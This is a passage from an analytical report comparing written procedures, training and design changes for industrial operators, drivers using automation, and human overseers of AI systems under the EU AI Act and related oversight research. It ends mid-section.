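| Koustanaï and colleagues | Manual, or manual and simulator practice | Drive with a collision warning | Practice led to better understanding and safer behaviour |
| Forster and colleagues | Manual or interactive tutorial | Use the automation at two levels | Both helped; the tutorial was better for the change between levels |
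| Singer and Jenness | Printed guide, video or demonstration | Drive on a highway and take over unexpectedly | The demonstration group was least likely to respond promptly |
| Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2020 | Brochure or spoken tutor | Switch the automation off when it cannot cope | The tutor group made fewer errors while the tutor was on, but not significantly fewer later |

No method consistently produced the best results, and the experiments measured different things, from quiz scores to reactions, so counting how often each method came out ahead would mean little. At most, they show that reading a manual prepares drivers poorly for deciding when to take over, and that some kinds of practice prepare them better. Mueller and colleagues' training helped people read one part of the display but not another, which suggests that the best method may also depend on which indicator the driver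 has to understand.

### What drivers use when nobody tells them to

All these researchers made sure that people read, watched or practised what they were given. Car owners usually have no such supervision. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, asked drivers to take a Ford Mustang Mach-E on a 107-mile route and use its partial automation. They told the drivers that the car was a prototype under study and made training materials available, but did not tell them to use the materials.

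Every driver had a simple flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video on the car's screen while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages that the car offered at preset points along the route. Drivers were significantly more likely to report using the interactive messages than the video or the flip-book, and more than 80 per cent of those offered the messages completed most or all of them.

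The timing may have mattered as much as the format. The car offered each message while the driver was using the automation, whereas a driver had to think of opening the flip-book. These differences barely showed in what people said afterwards. For each type of material, between 66 and 74 per cent said they would use it if they found it in a rental car. In *Consumer Driving Automation System Education*, which compared an owner's manual with multimedia, several participants said they would watch the video first and then read the manual for detail.

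Greatbatch and colleagues did not measure whether any of the materials made people drive better. Their results are still useful for choosing a control, because even good instructions don't help a driver who never opens them. The results also complicate the choice. Drivers in their focus groups rejected the idea of a demonstration by someone such as a car dealer, but Singer and Jenness's drivers rated that format most useful.

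### Text read beforehand and a procedure in hand

These experiments are limited as tests of written procedures, mainly because hardly any participants had a procedure to follow during the task. The drivers read a manual, put it away and drove. When fog appeared, they had to notice it, remember that the manual listed fog as a limit, and decide to act. Reading a manual beforehand is a form of training, and it can fail in the same ways as a lecture.

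An operator using a written procedure, such as the page for Tank 4, reads each step while doing it. The surgical teams also had their checklists in the room. If they had read the checklists a week earlier and worked from memory, the trial would have resembled the driving experiments, and the checklists might have looked much less effective.

Operators are also likely to remember the most important instructions least well. Singer and Jenness describe an experiment by Beggiato and colleagues (2015), who trained 15 drivers on adaptive cruise control and had them drive the same route ten times over two months. The drivers tended to forget the system's limits that they had learned about but never encountered on the road. For rare faults, reading a manual during induction is therefore a poor substitute for having the instructions open at the panel.

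The digital tutor came closest to giving drivers an instruction to follow as they drove. It reminded them about fog just before the fog appeared, so they only had to apply the reminder. The tutor group's advantage was clearest in the session with these reminders. This could mean that timely instructions work better than instructions read in advance, which would favour written procedures. But the same group was also getting feedback on its decisions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of the teaching.

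The driving experiments tested people who had only seconds to act, so they do not show that procedures are the weaker control for operators who have more time. Boelhouwer and colleagues calculated that a driver at 100 kilometres per hour had to switch off the automation at least 76 metres before the point of collision, a distance the car covers in less than three seconds. Reading beforehand may be the only realistic way for a driver to use a written instruction, and the experiments give good reason not to rely on it alone. The Tank 4 operator, however, has 20 minutes, and a crew in a control room can have one person read the steps while another carries them out.

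### What a fair trial would need

A fair trial would give one group of operators a procedure to use during the task, a second group training in how the system works, a third group both and a fourth neither. For Tank 4, the procedure would be the page by the panel. The training would cover the same faults and explain the same "inlet closed" light, with simulator practice and feedback. Everyone would first learn where the controls are, so that nobody failed just because they could not find a button.

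The two controls should start from the same list of known faults, and neither the writer nor the instructor should see the faults kept back for the test. Otherwise the result could reflect how much the writer and the instructor each knew, rather than the choice of control. The material for both controls should also put the same emphasis on what can go wrong, because Singer and Jenness's two versions differed so much in their effects. The researchers should record how much time operators spent learning and experts spent preparing each control, because an employer has to pay for both.

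The test would include some faults that the procedure covers directly and the trained operators have practised handling, and others that are new to everyone. A sticking level gauge would test whether operators notice a problem when no alarm sounds. Some runs should contain no fault, to detect needless shutdowns, which are comparable to the tutor group's unnecessary take-overs.

Researchers should test the operators without announcing the fault, first soon after training and again several months later. An immediate test overstates the benefit of training, because the operators have had no time to forget it. Researchers should record whether the operator noticed the problem, chose the right page, understood the indicators and took the right action, so that they can trace a failure to one of these steps. With only a single score for success, they could not tell whether people had ignored a good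 procedure or followed one that did not fit the fault.

Such a trial also needs more people than most of the driving experiments had. Suppose that 70 per cent of operators with one control respond correctly to a fault, and 85 per cent of those with the other. If each operator faces one fault, the usual formula for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level gives:

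n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.15² ≈ 118 operators in each group.

Testing each operator on eight faults reduces the number of operators needed by less than a factor of eight, because someone who handles one fault well will probably handle the next one well too. If the correlation between one operator's responses is 0.2, the trial needs about 36 operators in each group, or 144 in all. It would need even more to test whether the better control depends on the kind of fault.

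A simulated process plant suits this trial better than a car because the operator has time to read and researchers can safely introduce rare faults. Morris and Rouse (1985) and Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007) used simulated plants to compare rules with knowledge of the system. A trial for employers would also need to include experienced operators, who may need different help from beginners like those in Hammann and colleagues' study.

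## Choosing between a procedure, training and a change of design

An employer that must make a spending decision this year can't wait for a trial with 144 operators. Safety engineers, especially in the nuclear industry, instead estimate how likely an operator is to fail at a task under current conditions, then repeat the calculation with one condition improved.

### A worked estimate

SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses, is one of the simpler methods. Its manual, NUREG/CR-6883, dates from 2005. The analyst first decides whether the task is a diagnosis, such as working out why a tank is still filling, or an action, such as closing a valve. The base error probability is 1 per cent for a diagnosis and 0.1 per cent for an action.

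The analyst then rates eight conditions, known as performance shaping factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, displays and controls, fitness for duty, and work processes. Each rating has a multiplier, which is 1 for a normal rating and so leaves the estimate unchanged.

Suppose an operator at the invented plant has to work out why Tank 4 is still filling. The display is poor (a multiplier of 10), the procedures are available but poor (5), and the operator has low experience and training (10). The other five conditions are normal. The combined multiplier is 500, and 500 times 1 per cent is 500 per cent, which is impossible. For tasks with three or more unfavourable conditions, the manual therefore has a correction:

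corrected probability = (base × multiplier) / (base × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

For this task, that gives (0.01 × 500) / (0.01 × 499 + 1) = 5 / 5.99 ≈ 0.83.

The correction amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. If the base odds are 1 to 99, a multiplier of 500 makes them 500 to 99, or about five failures for every success. The probability of failure stays below 1 however large the multiplier is.

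The plant can now compare repairs, where a repair means bringing a condition up to normal.

| What the plant repairs | Combined multiplier | Estimated error probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 83% |
| Procedures | 100 | 50% |
| Training | 50 | 34% |
| Display | 50 | 34% |
| Procedures and training | 10 | 9% |
| Procedures and display | 10 | 9% |
| Display and training | 5 | 5% |
| All three | 1 | 1% |

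Every row uses the correction, although the manual requires it only for the first. Without the correction, repairing the procedures would give a failure probability of 0.01 × 100 = 1, so better procedures would appear to raise the chance of failure from 83 to 100 per cent.

On these figures, the plant should start with the display or the training and leave the procedures until last. But after any single repair, operators would still fail at least a third of the time. How much a repair lowers the failure rate also depends on when the plant makes it. Better procedures lower the rate by 33 percentage points if they come first and only 4 if they come last, though they divide the odds of failure by five either way.

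The plant might do as well without any of these repairs if an alarm sounded earlier. "Extra time" has a multiplier of 0.1, so an alarm early enough to provide it would also bring the estimate down to 34 per cent. The ranking is different for an action, where low training has a multiplier of 3 instead of 10, so repairing the procedures helps more than repairing the training.

### Where the multipliers come from

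The SPAR-H manual does not clearly explain where its numbers come from. Boring and Blackman (2007) reconstructed their origin in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*. Blackman had helped to develop the method. Many of the values come from THERP, a 1983 handbook of error probabilities for nuclear plants. The developers used their own judgement to match the handbook's tasks to SPAR-H's ratings, and extrapolated where they found no match.

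The multiplier of 10 for a poor display, for example, comes from THERP's estimates for valves. The handbook puts the chance of selecting the wrong valve at 1 per cent if the label is unclear and 0.1 per cent if the valve is clearly labelled and set apart. Picking the wrong valve is usually a slip, so these figures are a weak basis for estimating how much a poor display harms a diagnosis.

THERP has no figures for symptom-based procedures, so the developers extrapolated the multiplier of 0.5 from their values for bad procedures. If the plant replaced its poor procedures with symptom-based ones, the estimate would fall to 34 per cent, the same as if it fixed the display or the training, but that result depends on the extrapolated multiplier. The multiplier for having no procedure was 10 in the 1995 version of the method and is now 50.

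The training multiplier is the least well supported of the three in the example. The developers set it at 10 in 1995, based on THERP's figure for novices under stress, but Boring and Blackman list THERP's equivalent for the current rating as 2. With a multiplier of 2, the estimate before any repairs is 50 per cent. Repairing the training alone lowers it to 34 per cent, the procedures alone to 17 and the display alone to 9, so training goes from joint most effective repair to least effective.

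An analyst can also change the order by choosing a different rating. If the procedures are rated "incomplete" instead of "poor", their multiplier is 20 and repairing them becomes the best single step. Alternatively, the display might be rated "misleading" instead of "poor", because the "inlet closed" light is a command indication. The display's multiplier would then be 50, and repairing the display would leave a 34 per cent chance of error, against 72 per cent for training and 83 per cent for procedures.

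Even if each multiplier is accurate, multiplying them together may not give the correct combined effect. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (*Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, 2023) reviewed the literature for the NRC and interviewed eight experts who had developed or studied such methods. The experts generally described the form of their equations, often multiplication, as a historical convention. The papers that directly examined how to combine the effects tended to support addition. Most of the experts also believed that the conditions affect one another, as when a vague procedure confuses a beginner more than an experienced operator, whereas SPAR-H treats them as independent.

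The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS-ECA, adds the effects of most conditions. Adding the three SPAR-H effects in the same way gives a combined multiplier of 1 + 9 + 4 + 9 = 23, which lowers the estimate from 83 per cent to 23. Repairing the procedures lowers it further to 19 per cent, and repairing either the display or the training instead lowers it to 14. SPAR-H's multipliers were not designed to be added, so the new figures are no more reliable than the old ones, but they show how much of the apparent benefit of each repair depends on the convention for combining effects.

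Counts of errors in simulators can replace some of this judgement. Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the quantitative relation between PSFs and HEPs from full-scope simulator data*, set out to measure how performance shaping factors (PSFs) relate to human error probabilities (HEPs). Kim, Chang and Park (2022) discuss how to calculate error probabilities from two collections of simulator data, SACADA and HuREX. However, crews in such simulators are usually trained professionals with full sets of procedures, so their records are likely to be a poor test of the multipliers for low training and missing procedures.

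The NRC has also published lessons from an international study that compared the predictions of whole methods with simulator results. This is a useful check, but it can't validate an individual multiplier, because a method that overestimates the effect of training and underestimates that of procedures may still predict the right total.

Boring and Blackman warn analysts not to rely blindly on any method's estimates, and recommend comparing them with the plant's history, other analyses and the views of people who know the work. An employer can reasonably use SPAR-H to find a condition worth investigating, but a difference between 34 and 50 per cent is too unreliable to base a budget on.

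### HSE's decision chart

Once an employer decides that a task needs a written procedure, it must choose how detailed to make it. HSE's *Revitalising procedures* has a decision chart for this, with four questions. Answering yes to any of them leads to a step-by-step procedure, and answering no to all four leads to a job aid, such as a checklist, diagram or flowchart. The table applies the chart to the Tank 4 alarm and to a routine job at the same plant, adjusting the level in a tank of washing water.

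| Question | Responding to the Tank 4 alarm | Adjusting the washing-water level |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task safety critical? | Yes, because the tank could overflow | No, because an overflow runs into a drain |
| Is it highly complex? | Not needed | No |
| Is it rarely performed? | Not needed | No, operators do it every shift |
| Is the user inexperienced? | Not needed | No |
| Result | Step-by-step procedure | Job aid, such as a card with the normal levels |

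For the Tank 4 alarm, the first answer is enough to decide, so an operator with 20 years' experience gets the same page as a beginner. For the washing water, the document depends on who is on shift. If the operator were new, the last answer would be yes and they would need the full steps.

The chart is quick to use, but it doesn't account for the time available to act. A driver with three seconds to act can't use a step-by-step procedure, however critical the task. The chart also treats inexperience as a reason for a longer document, when training might remove the inexperience. Its purpose partly explains these gaps, because it is for choosing the kind of document, and HSE covers the larger decisions elsewhere in the same guidance. An employer should rely on people for a safety-critical task only if it can justify doing so, and should then provide both suitable training and suitable procedures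 or job aids.

### National Grid's trial

The chart applies to whole tasks, so it doesn't account for a rare task that consists largely of things operators do every week. *The Treatment of Generic Task Elements in Human Factors Critical Task Reviews* (Henderson, Burrows and Potts, 2019) describes a trial of a different approach at the major-hazard sites of National Grid, the British energy network company. Burrows and Potts worked for the company, and Henderson was a consultant on the trial.

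One example is preparing a high-pressure gas system for maintenance, which a site may do only once every few years. Operators isolate each section of pipe, vent the gas and purge the section with nitrogen so that no explosive mixture remains. To isolate the first section, they must close four powered valves, among others. Closing each one takes 20 to 30 separate actions, including venting the cavity inside it, disconnecting its power supply, and fitting locks and tags. A procedure listing every action would need about 100 lines for those four valves, even though the operators close valves like these routinely.

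National Grid instead put the detailed steps for closing a valve in one training document. An operator has to be competent at closing valves before doing any task that includes it, and needs periodic refresher training. The procedure the operator carries then needs only one line for each valve, such as "Close, vent & lock valve V1A", and a tick box.

Each rare task also has its own training document, which lists what the operator should know as well as do. For example, an operator preparing the gas system should be able to explain that the inboard valves come first to prove that both the inboard and outboard valves are holding. Unusual details stay in the procedure. If one valve turns the opposite way from the others, even an operator trained on the standard type needs to read that while at the valve.

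Henderson and colleagues argue that too much detail is itself a hazard. Experienced operators stop opening a procedure that is full of things they already know, and then miss the one step that is different this time. Inspectors can unintentionally make this worse. At another client's chemical plant, they challenged the lack of detail in steps such as "Add 200 litres of water", and the company assumed it had to write everything out. Henderson and colleagues think the company only had to show how it ensured that operators could add water correctly.

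This is a sensible division of labour, but the paper reports no error rates from before or after the change. Moving detail into training also makes operators rely on memory, and even skilled surgical teams did much worse from memory in the checklist trial. Closing a valve is a far more familiar job than managing a surgical crisis, but people often omit steps in familiar jobs too. National Grid's short line offers some protection because it still names the three results that matter. An operator who has closed and locked a valve can see the word "vent" before ticking the box. Shortening the line to "Isolate V1A" would remove that reminder.

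### Two statements from one regulator

The regulator, HSE, has given apparently conflicting advice on how far to trust procedures. Its *Operating procedures* describes clear, concise and accurate procedures as "the most effective measure to prevent, control and mitigate such events". But its general guidance on procedures warns that they "may not be the best way of controlling hazards", or at least should not be the only protection against human error.

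The two statements conflict much less when read in context. In the first, "such events" are major accidents in which failings by operators were the main contributing cause, and HSE is advising plants that already depend on operators acting correctly. The second is about controlling hazards in general, where the employer may still be able to avoid depending on an operator.

The rest of *Operating procedures* also puts design first. HSE wants companies, when they study a plant's hazards, to justify relying on human intervention instead of automatic systems. It reserves emergency procedures for departures from normal operation that design or control cannot deal with. It does not treat a procedure as sufficient by itself, and it asks for enough training to make operators fully conversant with the procedures.

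But the words "most effective" are still too strong. Even where a plant depends on its operators, better displays and better training are alternatives to better procedures, and HSE doesn't compare the three. Neither the SPAR-H multipliers nor the experiments on drivers provide a comparison. In SPAR-H, having no procedure and having a misleading display both carry a multiplier of 50. A more defensible claim is that operators who must carry out a hazardous task need a good procedure, and that writing one is an obvious first step for a plant that lacks it.

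### Why design usually comes first

Safety engineers rank ways of controlling a hazard in what they call the hierarchy of controls. The usual version has five levels:

1. Eliminate the hazard.
2. Substitute something less dangerous.
3. Add engineering controls, such as guards and automatic cut-offs.
4. Use administrative controls, which include both procedures and training.
5. Give people protective equipment.

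HSE applies the same principle when it tells employers to rely on a procedure only after making all reasonable attempts to remove or reduce the hazard. The hierarchy ranks procedures and training equally, so it gives employers a reason to prefer a design change to either but does not help them choose between the two.

Tank 4 could not overflow if each delivery held less liquid than the empty space in the tank. A separate high-level switch could also stop the pump, whatever the main gauge showed. The written procedure and simulator training work only if an operator notices the alarm and responds correctly every time, for as long as the plant runs. The switch can fail too, but it doesn't depend on an operator who may be tired or assume that this alarm is like the last one. SPAR-H has no multiplier for such a design change, because the change removes the operator's task instead of making it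 easier.

Some design changes help much less. If the plant fitted a position sensor to the inlet valve, the "inlet closed" light would show whether the valve had closed. This would be much better than a light that shows only that the valve had been commanded to close, but somebody would still have to look at the light. Some versions of the hierarchy therefore put warnings on a separate level, below engineering controls.

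Employers often skip the upper levels after an accident. HSE criticises companies for responding with more training or another procedure. It also suggests supporting procedures with design that makes the correct method hard to avoid. For example, the pump on Tank 4 could stay locked off until the shift supervisor turned a key, which would enforce the last line of the written procedure.

The US Navy chose a change of design in August 2019, when it announced that it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones. Two years earlier, the crew of the John S. McCain had lost track of which station controlled what. Rear Admiral William Galinis, who ran the Navy's ship programmes, said that crews had asked for throttles they could use, and described the touch-screen system as overly complex.

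With a pair of levers, one of the McCain's errors is much harder to make. If a sailor pulls back one lever and leaves the other forward, the sailor can feel the mismatch without looking, and others can see it from across the bridge. The sailor does not need to know what "ganged" means on a screen. Levers do less to prevent the other errors. Sailors who can transfer steering between stations still need to know how to do it and how to check who has it, so the NTSB's recommendations on written steps and demonstrated proficiency are still needed. The crews' preference for levers is weaker evidence than a count of errors with each kind of throttle would be.

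### Events that nobody designed for

The main objection to the hierarchy of controls is that designers cannot anticipate everything. For example, they can fit a cut-off to stop a tank overflowing only if they have thought of the ways it might overflow. Bainbridge pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tend to be rare and awkward. A plant that has spent its whole budget on design may have nobody prepared to handle them.

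A design change can also introduce new errors. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island was a design change. The Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS software was an engineering control, and it created an emergency for the pilots when it responded to one faulty sensor. The touch screens on the McCain had replaced simpler controls. In each case, the operators needed to understand the new design better than they did.

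This is a strong argument against replacing operators' competence with design, but a much weaker one for procedures, because their writers can't foresee everything either. For this reason, HSE says that employers must ultimately rely on a competent workforce, as well as on identifying the main hazards correctly. Symptom-based procedures can cover unforeseen faults, but only those that change a reading the writer included. For other unforeseen faults, the operator has to reason from an understanding of the plant.

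The reply does not justify leaving a known hazard in place, either. If a plant knows its inlet valve can stick and a switch can prevent the overflow, it has no good reason to rely on an operator's alertness instead. Ideally the switch would also give operators more time for problems nobody has listed. But they would rarely have to stop the pump themselves, so they would become less practised at dealing with a rising level. The plant should therefore keep the written procedure and the simulator sessions after it fits the switch, and some of those sessions should simulate the switch failing.

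## What AI oversight rules ask of instructions and of overseers

The owner of Tank 4 can largely decide how to divide its effort between procedures, training and design, but organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes have less freedom under the European Union's AI Act. The Act places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and on deployers, which use the system in their work. Its most detailed rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or mark exams.

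The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* contain most of the duties that concern instructions and overseers, and the Omnibus did not change their wording.

Suppose a company uses an AI system to score job applicants from 0 to 100, and a recruiter oversees it. An applicant who scores 12 may be a weak candidate, or the software may have failed to read the two columns of her CV. A recruiter who does not know the software can fail this way will probably reject her. The recruiter can misread the score, which is a status indicator, just as an operator can misread the "inlet closed" light.

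### Instructions, design and people

*Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply correct, complete and concise instructions that deployers can understand. The instructions must cover the system's known limits and the measures for human oversight, so the recruiter's company should learn from them that a very low score can mean an unreadable CV.

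Article 13 mainly requires the provider to supply instructions, which a recruiter may read once and forget. It doesn't require the provider to check that readers understand them, although the provider could easily do this by giving the instructions to ten recruiters and asking what a score of 12 might mean.

Article 14 mainly requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and bring the system to a safe stop.

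Providers also have to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. This requirement is modest, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still give in to it. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, drivers who heard a warning about trusting the car too much made no better decisions than the others. Article 14 permits, but doesn't require, a design that hides the scoring system's score until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion, which would at least prevent her from copying the score.

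The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider the double check disproportionate.

Article 9 of the Act puts the controls in an order familiar to safety engineers. Providers must first reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the remaining risks, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

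Article 26 requires the deploying company to take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to the instructions, and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the company has reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Somebody at the company therefore has to understand the system well enough to recognise when the instructions are no longer safe to follow.

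*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft Act for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. Article 26 partly addresses this by stating what kind of person the deployer must choose as an overseer. But it does not define the "necessary" competence or require anyone to test it. A company could show its recruiters a one-hour video and declare them competent, and outsiders might not question this until something went badly wrong.

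### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 applies to AI systems in general, not only high-risk ones. The European Commission's question-and-answer page *AI Literacy* explained that the original article required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that "support the development" of AI literacy. Under the new text, nobody has to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

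The European Union's stated reasons, in the regulation's preamble, are that stringent obligations did not suit every kind of provider and deployer and created extra work, particularly for smaller firms. This argument is fair for a shop that uses a chatbot to draft its newsletter, but weaker for staff who oversee consequential decisions. Article 26 still applies to those staff if the system is high-risk.

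The change probably affects the rule's ambition more than it affects assessment. Even under the old wording, companies did not need formal certification, according to the law firm CMS in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*. CMS advised them to keep records of training sessions and workshops, but such records prove only that staff attended.

| Duty | Who has it | Met mainly by | Test of competence |
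|---|---|---|---|
| Supply clear instructions (Article 13) | Provider | A document, with some design | None |
| Make effective oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | Design, sometimes with measures for the deployer | None |
| Follow the instructions (Article 26) | Deployer | Working practices based on a document | None |
| Assign suitable overseers (Article 26) | Deployer | People's competence and authority | None, although they must be competent |
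| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Both | Training and other support | None, and no set level for any individual |

### When the duties apply

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties start later, and the Omnibus set new dates for them, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as the one that scores job applicants.
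- 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

The duties do not apply to systems already in use before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

The Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 13 and 14 for AI in some regulated products, if product law already gives equal or better protection. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26. Cars, aircraft and ships' equipment mostly fall outside these duties, because the EU regulates them through their own laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. When the Commission writes new rules on AI safety components in aviation, for example, it has to take Articles 13 and 14 into account, but the Omnibus does not mention Article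 26 there.

A company preparing for December 2027 has little detail to work from. Technical standards are late, which the EU cites as one reason for the Omnibus. Until the standards appear, providers can consult guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. The Omnibus requires the Commission's guidelines on the Act to cover Article 26. Those guidelines would be a sensible place to explain how a deployer should check an overseer's competence.

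### How the United States licenses nuclear operators

Anyone who works the controls of an American commercial reactor, or directs that work, needs a personal licence from the NRC under Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. A licence is for a particular plant and lasts six years.

Applicants take a written examination and an operating test. The written examination covers both controls, since it includes the plant's procedures and how its instruments and safety systems work. In the operating test, applicants must show they can recognise alarms and status signals, take the right action and explain what instrument readings mean. This lets an examiner test for the kind of misreading that occurred at Three Mile Island.

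After they first pass, operators follow a continuing requalification programme that runs in cycles of no more than two years and includes a comprehensive written examination. They also take an operating test every year and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active. If they fail to requalify, the NRC can require further training before they return to licensed duties.

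A licence does not guarantee competence, since the operators who made errors at Three Mile Island were licensed. The existence of a demanding licensing system also does not show how many errors it prevents, because no plant runs with unlicensed operators for comparison.

It would also be hard to copy the whole system for AI. A reactor's control room changes slowly, and its operators can train on a simulator that closely resembles it. But the scoring system's provider might update it several times a year, so the recruiter could pass a test on a version that is no longer in use.

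The company could still apply the principle. It could give the recruiter 50 past applications with their scores, including some sound scores and some that experts have already established are wrong, and why. She would have to catch most of the wrong scores without overriding too many of the sound ones. The company would authorise her to oversee the system only once she had passed, and would test her again after a major update. For a hiring system, the test might take an afternoon.

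### Remote assistants and management standards

Driverless cars also have overseers. A remote assistant watches from a control centre and helps when the car's software cannot resolve a situation, for example by confirming that the car may drive around a parked lorry. A remote driver steers the car from a distance.

Rules for supervising driverless vehicles have tended to put the responsibility on the company. California's 2018 regulations for testing driverless cars required manufacturers to train their remote operators and certify that each one had completed enough training to do the job safely, but left manufacturers to judge what was enough. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensing the companies that oversee journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle. This lets an outside authority examine the company, which is different from examining the individual operator.

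ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires organisations that follow it to determine what competence their people need, ensure that they have it and keep evidence of it. The standard covers AI management in general and sets no examination for overseers. A company could meet the requirement with a rigorous test or with much weaker evidence, depending on what its auditor accepts.

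### Green's objection

A better test would not help if most people cannot do the job, and Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that they often cannot. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they commonly relied on people to correct an algorithm's errors, even though research suggested that people could not do this reliably.

Green's second criticism follows from the first. Officials who can point to a human overseer find it easier to justify using a faulty or controversial algorithm. The overseer may also get the blame for errors they had little chance of catching. On this view, a weak oversight rule can be worse than none, because it makes a system that would otherwise have been rejected look safe enough to use.

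He proposed reversing the burden of proof. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the decision before the agency went ahead.

The objection to the AI Act is strongest against the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, since awareness may change very little. It is weaker against Article 14 as a whole, which requires systems that people can oversee "effectively". A strict regulator could take that word to mean that providers must test their systems on realistic overseers, while a lenient one could accept a stop button and a page of warnings.

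### Conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers have replied by specifying what overseers need to succeed. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) summarise four conditions that Sterz and colleagues consider jointly necessary and sufficient. Overseers must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise and reduce the risks, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for instance) and be motivated to do the job properly. The operators at Three Mile Island met the first condition, because they could have closed the block valve at any time, but not the second.

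Faas and colleagues also ran workshops that illustrate how easily an organisation can neglect such conditions. They told 12 computer scientists and psychologists that university regulations required a person to oversee an AI system that graded tests. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Among other things, participants wanted a clearer idea of what the overseer was supposed to do. The workshops explored what overseers need but did not test whether meeting those needs would help them catch more errors.

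The fullest reply is *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An organisation therefore can't demonstrate effective oversight just by naming an overseer. The paper lists three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening, which the table applies to the recruiter.

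| Precondition | How it might fail | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | The screen doesn't show that the software could not read the CV | Design |
| The overseer detects it | The warning is on a page that she rarely opens | Design, or training in where to look |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | She takes "low confidence" to mean a weak applicant | A clearer label, an instruction or training |
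| The overseer is able to act | She needs her manager's permission to change a score | More authority |
| The intervention is feasible | She has 15 seconds for each application | More time or fewer applications |

Written instructions and training are possible remedies for the second and third failures, but can do little about the other three.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight between people who work on different timescales. The recruiter checks individual scores in what they call the real-time layer. She cannot be expected to notice that the system gives slightly lower scores to women, because the pattern may appear only across thousands of applications. Someone in the systemic layer, such as a developer with access to all the scores, could find the pattern and have the system retrained. In a third layer, compliance staff enforce the law and the company's contracts. This division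 is a good answer to Green's criticism where a rule expects one person to catch everything, though it requires people in different layers to communicate.

Adding people can also weaken oversight. The researchers tried their template for documenting oversight on four uses of AI, and in the hiring case they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen with the Act's double check of biometric matches, so it matters that the two people confirm the match separately.

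The four trials suggest that the template helps people think through their arrangements and find gaps. The trials did not measure whether using the template reduced harm, which is the researchers' own criterion for effective oversight. Someone who shares Green's doubts could reasonably ask for that evidence before relying on the framework.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Gaube and colleagues accept that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, and that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact. Green does not claim that every kind of oversight must fail, and his proposal would let an agency go ahead if it had good evidence. A competence test would supply some of that evidence. If one recruiter fails it, she may need more training, but if nearly everyone fails despite good training and enough time, the company should redesign the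 system or stop using it for that purpose.

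## Whether instructions or training help people catch AI errors

An operator who doubts the "inlet closed" light on Tank 4 can look at the flow meter. A doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis often has no similarly quick check. The model explains a wrong diagnosis as fluently and neatly as a right one, so she can't tell them apart by how they read. She can compare the answer with the patient's notes and her own knowledge, but that means redoing much of the work she hoped to avoid.

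A related difficulty is that people who write procedures for AI cannot list every possible failure in advance. An inlet valve can stick open, stick shut or leak, and one page by the panel can cover all three. A language model can invent a test result, overlook a drug that the patient takes, reason badly from correct facts or fail in many other ways. Gaube and colleagues point out that, unlike older automation, AI systems are probabilistic and opaque, their performance can drift over time, and systems that act by themselves over several steps can go wrong in new ways. A procedure written for last year's model may also omit errors that the current model makes and warn of some that it no longer makes.

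Gaube and colleagues describe three ways an overseer can be effective, in increasing order of difficulty. The overseer can take over when the system fails, detect and override its errors, or work with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. Drivers and control room operators often have to take over, and an alarm may prompt them. Someone who reviews AI output has to detect errors, usually without an alarm.

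### Where a fixed check still works

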